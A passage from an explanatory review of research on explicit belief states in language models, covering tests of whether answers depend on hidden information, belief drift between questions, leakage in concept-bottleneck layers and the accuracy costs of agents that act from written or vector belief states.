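The subtraction cancels out lucky guesses, since a guess is equally likely to match either scene. This test intervenes on the input and shows that the answers depend on something the character shouldn't know.

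Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked in a separate query whether the character could hear and understand the speech, 10 of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes with foreign speech. In the scenes where the models answered correctly, net use was still 68 points, so misreading the scene doesn't explain why they used the speech. One reply stated the correct belief and then violated it: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

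The hidden facts affected the characters' choices as well as their conversation. In four of the models, when characters had to search one of two places, changing the hidden fact raised the share who chose the place that matched it by 49 to 63 percentage points.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better, staying at or below 9 points in the main conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, but fell to 3 points with more reasoning. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, Gemma-4-31B's net use for unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points. Results from a dependence test in one format may therefore not hold for the same model in another.

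Removing the hidden information from the input was the most reliable remedy. Zhang replaced each event that the character couldn't access with what the character could still observe, such as a person appearing to put something away. This lowered average net use of the hidden information from 60.7 points to zero, and the models could still talk about what the character was allowed to know. Stating the limits of the character's knowledge more clearly also helped, but many models still used information beyond those limits.

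### Beliefs that change between questions

A dependence test assumes that the model has a belief before anyone asks about it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with a guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten items of another kind, and told it to secretly choose one and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the model there which one it had chosen. The main game continued without this question, so asking it couldn't affect later answers.

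The model has no reason to change its target, since the game gives it no new information about what it chose. All the models changed it anyway. The drift rate is the share of turns on which the reported target changed:

| Model | Numbers | Other things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |

Nearly every game contained at least one change. Letting the models reason reduced drift in some cases and increased it in others. All four models are much less capable than the best current ones, so newer models may be more stable.

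GPT-4o's answers in the main game never contradicted each other, even though its reported target kept changing. This is possible because several candidates can fit the same answers. If the model has said that its animal has some white parts, both a polar bear and a panda fit. The model could answer each question in a way that suits at least one remaining candidate and pick a target only when asked for one. In that case, the model forms the belief when it reports it, and it had no hidden target for its earlier answers to depend on.

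Training can make the reported target more stable without making the answers more consistent. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B in two ways. Penalising changes in the model's probabilities for the ten targets cut the drift rate from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained contradictory answers. Ordinary training on the replies to the target question only reduced the drift rate to 32%, but contradictions appeared in just 14% of games. If the answers depended closely on the reported target, drift and contradictions should have fallen together.

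A story about an apple is an easier case than a secret choice because the facts are in the text and the model can work them out again each time. In their experiments with boxes, Tang and colleagues found that the model gathered information only after a question. Such a model could give stable reports without keeping a record. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's states must be over time to count as beliefs, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. In the guessing game, writing the choice into the conversation kept it stable.

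### Extra information in the belief layer

A developer can also build dependence into a model by forcing every answer to pass through the beliefs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced a design of this kind for images:

concepts = g(input)

prediction = f(concepts)

For an X-ray of a knee, g might estimate whether bone spurs are present, and f would predict the severity of arthritis from these estimates alone. If a doctor corrects the estimate for bone spurs, the prediction can change. In a model that predicts the concepts and the severity side by side, correcting a concept can't change the predicted severity. The breakpoint transformer is closer to the side-by-side design, with beliefs in place of concepts.

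A concept layer can carry information that its labels don't show, which is called leakage. This can happen because the layer's estimates are usually numbers rather than yes-or-no values. Suppose a belief layer gives "John is in the kitchen" a score of 0.97 when Mary has the apple and 0.93 when she doesn't. Anyone reading the layer would take both scores to mean "true", but the part of the model that writes the answer can use the difference to tell whether Mary has the apple. The answer then depends on the numbers in the belief layer, but not on the belief that John is in the kitchen.

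In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained one network to estimate two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained neither digit. They then trained a second network to decide from these two estimates whether each digit was odd or even. The correct label for both concepts was always "no", which gives no help in telling odd from even. The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

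The first network hadn't learned anything about odd and even numbers, because the researchers trained it before the second one. The leak arose because a classifier's probability for "is a 4" reflects how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits. Some digits are generally closer to that boundary than others, so the exact probability gives some information about which digit is in the image.

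Training both networks together can cause more leakage, because training then pushes the concept layer to carry any information that helps the final prediction. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model two of the three concepts needed for a task. With the true values of those two concepts, the best possible AUROC is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the missing concept through the other two.

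Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If c is the true value of a concept, ĉ is the model's estimate and y is the correct final answer, the layer leaks information about the answer when:

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

A layer can leak information, meaning that its estimate of a concept contains more information about the answer, or about other concepts, than the true value of the estimated concept does.

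Leakage makes corrections unreliable. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so during training the model may come to encode signs of spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also erase or change that information, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

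One way to detect leakage is to make the concept labels useless and see whether the model still works. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that does this by shuffling the labels across the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about their images, so a model without leakage should do no better than chance. Of the four designs tested, two stayed at or near chance and a third leaked slightly. The fourth remained almost as accurate as with the correct labels, because its final step read exact scores.

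Rounding every estimate to true or false removes the extra digits. Parisini and colleagues say that a model can't leak extra information through its concepts if it rounds them and learns them separately from the task. But a large set of true-or-false values can still work as a code. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect. A belief state with 200 truth values could easily hold such a code, especially if the model learns the beliefs and the answers together.

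*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because people rarely list every concept a task requires. A model that classifies animals without the concept "has scales" will struggle with reptiles unless it gets the missing information another way. On this view, a leaky model is acceptable if its predictions are accurate and still respond correctly when someone corrects the concepts. Training can encourage this by also penalising wrong predictions made with all the concepts set to their true values.

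This is a reasonable standard for a model that people will correct, but less suitable for one they want to audit, because an answer can respond properly to corrections and still rest partly on information that the belief state doesn't show. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a belief state lacking concepts the task needs can't fully explain the answers, whether or not it leaks. A developer can at least estimate the size of the problem by rounding the beliefs to true, false or unknown and having the model answer again. If many answers change, those answers depended on something other than the truth values that people can read.

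## What does keeping explicit beliefs cost in task accuracy?

A model loses little accuracy when it reports explicit beliefs beside its answers, but it can lose a great deal when it has to work from those beliefs alone. Training can remove much of that loss. Accuracy here means end-task accuracy, which is how often a system's final answers are right, regardless of whether its beliefs are.

### Beliefs trained beside the answers

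*Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* gives this total loss for a model that learns to answer questions as well as report beliefs:

total loss = λ₁ × belief loss + λ₂ × question-answering loss + λ₃ × writing loss

The last term is for the two writing tasks. The researchers set the three weights (λ) by hand and usually left out the belief loss for the first five to ten passes through the data.

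Joint training could make the answers more or less accurate. Each training step reduces a mixture of losses, so a change that improves the beliefs may make the answers worse. But if the encoder keeps track of who has the apple, the model should also answer questions about the apple more accurately.

Richardson and colleagues compared the joint model with a T5 of the same size that they trained on questions alone. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

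| Test questions | Questions only | Questions and beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR, familiar lengths | 99.78 ± 0.19 | 99.75 ± 0.19 | −0.03 |
| CLUTRR, longer stories | 75.13 ± 0.94 | 74.84 ± 0.89 | −0.29 |
| bAbI, familiar types | 97.29 ± 0.14 | 94.9 ± 0.60 | −2.4 |
| bAbI, harder questions | 69.09 ± 0.79 | 70.51 ± 0.29 | +1.4 |

Both CLUTRR differences are well within the variation between runs. The drop on familiar bAbI questions exceeds that variation, at four times the larger of the two standard deviations. The gain on the harder bAbI questions is less than twice the larger standard deviation, which is weak evidence with only three runs of each model. Replacing T5 with BART made a bigger difference on those harder questions, lowering accuracy from 69.1% to 67.2%.

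Wrong answers on bAbI nearly doubled, from 2.7% to 5.1%, which the paper calls "a mere 2% degradation". Beliefs may not be the only cause. Joint training on bAbI took a lot of compute, so the researchers started it from a model that had already learned to report beliefs, while the comparison model started from ordinary T5. The beliefs were 98.5% accurate with or without the questions.

A developer might still be better off using the beliefs to check the answers. On the rough estimates for bAbI given earlier, at most about 1.5% of answers would be both wrong and unflagged, compared with 2.7% for the model without explicit beliefs. But someone would have to review the 4% to 6% of answers that the check flags.

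### The cost in labels

The labels required may be a bigger drawback than lost accuracy. The bAbI training set has 3,500 stories with about 200 truth values each, or roughly 700,000 labels in total, while training on questions alone takes one answer per story. A program supplied these truth values, but a person who spent five seconds on each would need nearly 1,000 hours.

Richardson and colleagues list the work of hand labelling among the main limitations of their method, and getting labels with little engineering effort was still an open problem for them. Later systems mostly avoid hand labelling by taking the truth from a simulator, asking another language model to judge the beliefs, or rewarding beliefs that preserve what the system has just observed.

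### Acting from a written belief state

A belief bottleneck is a design in which the system must answer or act from its belief state alone, without the original text or history. Developers usually want one to save memory, because an agent that takes hundreds of steps builds up a very long history. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, which they revised in 2026, have a language model take two steps on every turn:

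1. Update: the model reads the instructions, its old belief state, its last action and what happened next. It then writes a new belief state.
2. Act: the model reads only the instructions and the new belief state, and chooses its next action.

In one game of Wordle, where the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word, DeepSeek R1's belief state listed R as in the word and C, O, N and Y as excluded. R1 guessed "stare", and the feedback showed that A and R were in the right places and the other three letters were absent. Its new belief state listed seven excluded letters, with A third and R fourth. These conclusions replaced its earlier guesses, which R1 no longer had.

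The researchers first tested the bottleneck without any training, on tasks such as Wordle, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. It lowered performance by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same models working from the full history. In the first version of the study, though, Gemini did about as well with the bottleneck as without it on most tasks. It did much better with the bottleneck on a murder mystery, where it tended to keep gathering clues until it ran out of turns if it had the full history. That version used 40 examples of each task, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Current models are much more capable than these three and may lose less performance.

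Lidayan and colleagues read the models' belief states to find out what went wrong. Some failures came from omissions. When a customer answered "I'm not sure", the model often left its belief state unchanged, so nothing there showed that it had asked the question, and it asked again. In other cases the model had the information but drew the wrong conclusion, for example by assuming that a secret code couldn't contain the same digit twice.

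The model could also make up past feedback when updating its beliefs. In Mastermind, the player guesses a four-digit code and is told how many digits are right. In one game, the code was 4518 and DeepSeek R1 guessed 4517. The feedback was that three digits were right and in place and the other was not in the code. Given R1's earlier beliefs, three codes were still possible: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But in its update, R1 used feedback on a guess it had never made and concluded that the last digit must be 7. Its new belief state listed only 4527 and 4537, leaving out the correct code.

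R1 could have found that there was no such guess if it had seen the full history. With the bottleneck, it could recover only if later feedback contradicted its beliefs, and by then it would have wasted turns. Comparing its next guess with its beliefs wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since 4527 fits them.

### Writing beliefs but keeping the history

The bottleneck makes the model write down its beliefs and also stops it from reading its history. To separate these two effects, Lidayan and colleagues ran a control in which the model wrote a belief state on every turn but could still read the full history.

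In the first version of the study, this control rarely did better than the full history alone and sometimes did substantially worse. So writing beliefs can lower accuracy even when the model still has the full history.

The written beliefs also had less influence on what the model did. DeepSeek R1 tended to ignore them and work everything out again from the history. In one Wordle game, its belief state already gave the word as S_ART, but R1 went back through its guesses one by one, got confused about the last letter, and eventually arrived at the same pattern. When it had only the belief state, it reasoned from that directly. On tasks where the bottleneck didn't lower its success rate, it used 62% fewer reasoning tokens to choose an action.

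### Rewarding good beliefs

Lidayan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models to work with the bottleneck. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. A reward for finishing the task gives little indication of which belief was wrong, so the researchers added belief grading, in which the model writes several versions of the same belief update and gets a higher reward for the better ones.

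They tried this on a deduction game similar to Wordle, in which the model has to find a three-character code. A program worked out from the history which characters were still possible in each position, and rewarded a belief state only if it matched exactly. These are the average numbers of wrong guesses after training, so lower is better:

| Design | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 8.3 |
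| Bottleneck, reward for the task only | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Bottleneck, reward for beliefs as well | 9.0 | 8.3 |

Without belief grading, models with the bottleneck needed one or two more guesses than with the full history. Belief grading eliminated this disadvantage for both models. The smaller model then averaged 0.7 fewer guesses with the bottleneck than with the full history, but that difference is not much more than the uncertainty in the two averages (standard errors of 0.4 and 0.2), so it doesn't show that the bottleneck is better.

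Few real tasks have a program that can compute the correct beliefs. For a coding task, the researchers used a reward that needs no labels:

reward = log Pr(latest observation | old beliefs, last action, new beliefs)

The reward is high if the model can reconstruct what it has just observed from its new beliefs and what it already had. This encourages the model to keep information but doesn't test whether its conclusions are correct. A belief state containing "John gave the apple to Mary, so John has the apple" could score well because it preserves the event.

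In the coding task, the model gets a vague description of a Python function, can ask a simulated user up to ten questions, and then has to write the function. Ten hidden tests check the result:

| Design | Tests passed | All ten tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 39.3% |
| Bottleneck, reward for the task only | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| Bottleneck, reward for beliefs as well | 47.9% | 35.6% |

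Belief grading cut the gap relative to the full history from 12% to 8% in tests passed, and from 20% to 9% in functions that passed every test. Lidayan and colleagues summarise this as a cut from 21% to 8%, but those two figures seem to come from different columns. Belief grading also needed half as many training steps.

On a third task, the task reward alone was enough to avoid a clear loss of accuracy. The model had to answer up to 16 questions by searching a database. With 16 questions, it averaged 3.4 correct answers with the bottleneck and 3.6 with the full history, a difference smaller than the standard error. The bottleneck also cut the peak amount of text in memory to about a ninth.

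A further penalty for long belief states reduced the memory again without hurting accuracy at 16 questions, but it left less to check because the shortened records no longer listed what the model still had to find out. One record also mistakenly gave a belief about "110 West 7th Street" when the question was about a building at 200 West Street.

### Separate claims with degrees of certainty

A written summary usually gives one version of events and leaves out how sure the model is of each part. *Agent-BRACE*, published in May 2026, splits the belief state into separate claims and gives each one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". One model writes the claims. A second model reads the goal, the claims and the latest observation, then chooses the action, so it relies on the claims only for earlier events.

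Both models learn by reinforcement learning. The second model's reward depends only on finishing the task. The model that writes the claims gets several rewards, one of which measures how well it updates them:

tracking reward = new facts added / (new facts added + new facts missed) × (1 − outdated claims / all claims)

Suppose the latest observation is that John gives Mary the apple. The model adds "Mary has the apple" but leaves "John has the apple" among its four claims. It has recorded the only new fact, but one of the four claims is out of date, so the reward is 1 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.75. This penalises the kind of contradiction that the breakpoint transformer's loss ignores. Another reward compares each claim with the true state of the game and gives half credit if the claim is right but the label is too confident or too cautious. A language model judges the claims for both rewards.

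The tests were text adventures in which the agent explores rooms to complete a quest, find treasure or cook a meal. The researchers trained on quests only. These are the percentages of games won, compared with a model that they trained to act from the full history:

| Model and design | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, full history | 56.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
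| Qwen2.5-3B, Agent-BRACE | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, full history | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

The beliefs improved accuracy in every case except the larger model on cooking. There, the model did worse with them than with the full history, and no better than before any training (69.5%). The drop of more than six points is much larger than the variation between runs.

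The setup of the comparison somewhat favours explicit beliefs. Agent-BRACE uses two trained models, while the alternative uses one. Training games lasted at most 15 steps but test games could last 100, and the full history eventually became too long for the model to read. Some of the gain may therefore come from the input being shorter, regardless of what it contains.

Training the belief writer made a large difference. When the researchers left it fixed and trained only the model that acts, the averages fell to 51.3% and 56.7%, below the full-history models. It is less clear whether the improvement came from more accurate beliefs. Removing the tracking and correctness rewards lowered the 4B model's average only from 79.3% to 75.3%, and its score on cooking rose to 82.0%.

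The paper evaluates the labels with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. The paper describes this as better than chance, but calling every claim 50% likely would score 0.25. The score is poor partly because the paper counted "unknown" as a probability of zero, even though more than half of the claims with that label were true. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true. A checker could reasonably rely on those and return no verdict for "unknown" claims.

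### Beliefs stored as vectors

Text is an awkward way to store several possibilities at once. If an agent writes that the apple is possibly in the kitchen and possibly in the garden, the two claims don't say that it must be in exactly one of them. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, an October 2026 paper, avoid text altogether and keep the beliefs as vectors. One part, c, stores what the agent has established. Eight others, d₁ to d₈, each represent a different possibility and have weights w₁ to w₈ that add up to one. The model learns to predict sets of facts from them:

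Pr(all the facts) = Σ wᵢ × Pr(fact 1 | c, dᵢ) × Pr(fact 2 | c, dᵢ) × …

If there are two possibilities with a weight of 0.5 each, one with the apple in the kitchen and the other with it in the garden, the probability that it is in both places is 0.5 × (1 × 0) + 0.5 × (0 × 1) = 0. A system that stored only a separate probability of 0.5 for each place and treated the two as independent would give 0.25. Under the formula, beliefs can satisfy the constraint that the apple is in only one place, but they don't have to, because a single possibility can itself leave the apple's location uncertain.

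Ding and colleagues tested this on household chores and science experiments described in text, scored by the percentage of tasks completed, and on a grid world and a survival game, scored by the percentage of progress made. PABU is an earlier system that keeps a written record of its progress and of selected observations.

| System | Chores | Science | Grid world | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
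| Qwen3-8B, trained, full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Agent-BRACE | 30.5 | 28.0 | 71.7 | 7.0 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

LAMB did at least as well as the other systems on every task, and far better on two. Agent-BRACE did much worse than the full-history model on three of the four tasks. The Agent-BRACE paper reports a very similar score for its system on household chores (30.7%), but its full-history model got only 27.9%. Whether written beliefs appear to reduce accuracy therefore depends a good deal on how well the alternative is trained.

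The beliefs explain only part of LAMB's lead. When Ding and colleagues trained a version whose actions couldn't use the beliefs, it still completed 80.0% of the chores. That is 12.5 points below the full system but 17.5 points above the full-history model, so much of the lead must come from other differences in design or training. A full history also doesn't necessarily hurt performance, since Gemini 3 Flash used one and completed 97.5% of the chores without special training.

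Nobody can read these beliefs directly, so they are not explicit in the sense used here. A trained probe can partly recover their contents, but it has the weaknesses described earlier. Eight steps after the agent had made one of four observations, a probe correctly identified which one 98% of the time. LAMB also relies on facts from a simulator during training. Without them, it completed 86.5% of the chores instead of 92.5%.

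### Does a stronger link to the answers cost more?

These results suggest a trade-off. Reporting beliefs beside the answers lowers accuracy only slightly, but the model can ignore those beliefs. A bottleneck makes the answers depend more on the beliefs, so any error or omission in the beliefs carries through to the answers. This can lower accuracy substantially unless developers train the beliefs for the purpose.

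No study has compared a breakpoint-style report with a bottleneck on the same task. The 2022 experiments used short generated stories and one small model, while the bottleneck experiments used games and other tasks with many steps. Errors can build up more over long tasks, so part of the difference in accuracy loss could come from the tasks.

The three-character code game provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. Besides the designs in the table above, Lidayan and colleagues trained a model that wrote beliefs and kept its history. The beliefs helped at first, but by the end of training this model did about as well as one with the history alone. In the same game, the bottleneck added about one guess without belief grading and none with it. These results fit the pattern, but they come from one small game, and the control differs from the breakpoint transformer because the model can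 read its own beliefs before it acts.

The evidence on how closely actions follow beliefs is even weaker. The finding that DeepSeek R1 ignored its written beliefs comes from reading examples of its reasoning. None of these studies changed a single belief and measured how often the action changed with it. The newer designs, Agent-BRACE and LAMB, also let the agent see the latest observation as well as its beliefs, so it can act without relying on them. LAMB still reached 80.0% without beliefs.

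Accurate beliefs don't seem to reduce task accuracy much in themselves. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, built belief states by hand for three text-based environments and let language models consult them at any time. A model could query an object's location, and a program would list the places the object could still be, with the most likely first. The models needed no further training and didn't have to use the answer.

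Access to these beliefs generally helped, especially on tasks that were hard for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could already do most of the household chores and science tasks, so it gained only a little speed there, but it improved substantially in the grid world. In one chore, it had to heat an egg that was in the rubbish bin. Without the beliefs, it searched the kitchen until it ran out of steps, but with them it tried the fridge, the worktop and the microwave, asked again, and found the egg.

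These belief states were accurate because the researchers knew the rules for placing objects in each game, and a program updated the beliefs after every observation. Kumar and colleagues leave open how a system could learn equally accurate beliefs on its own.
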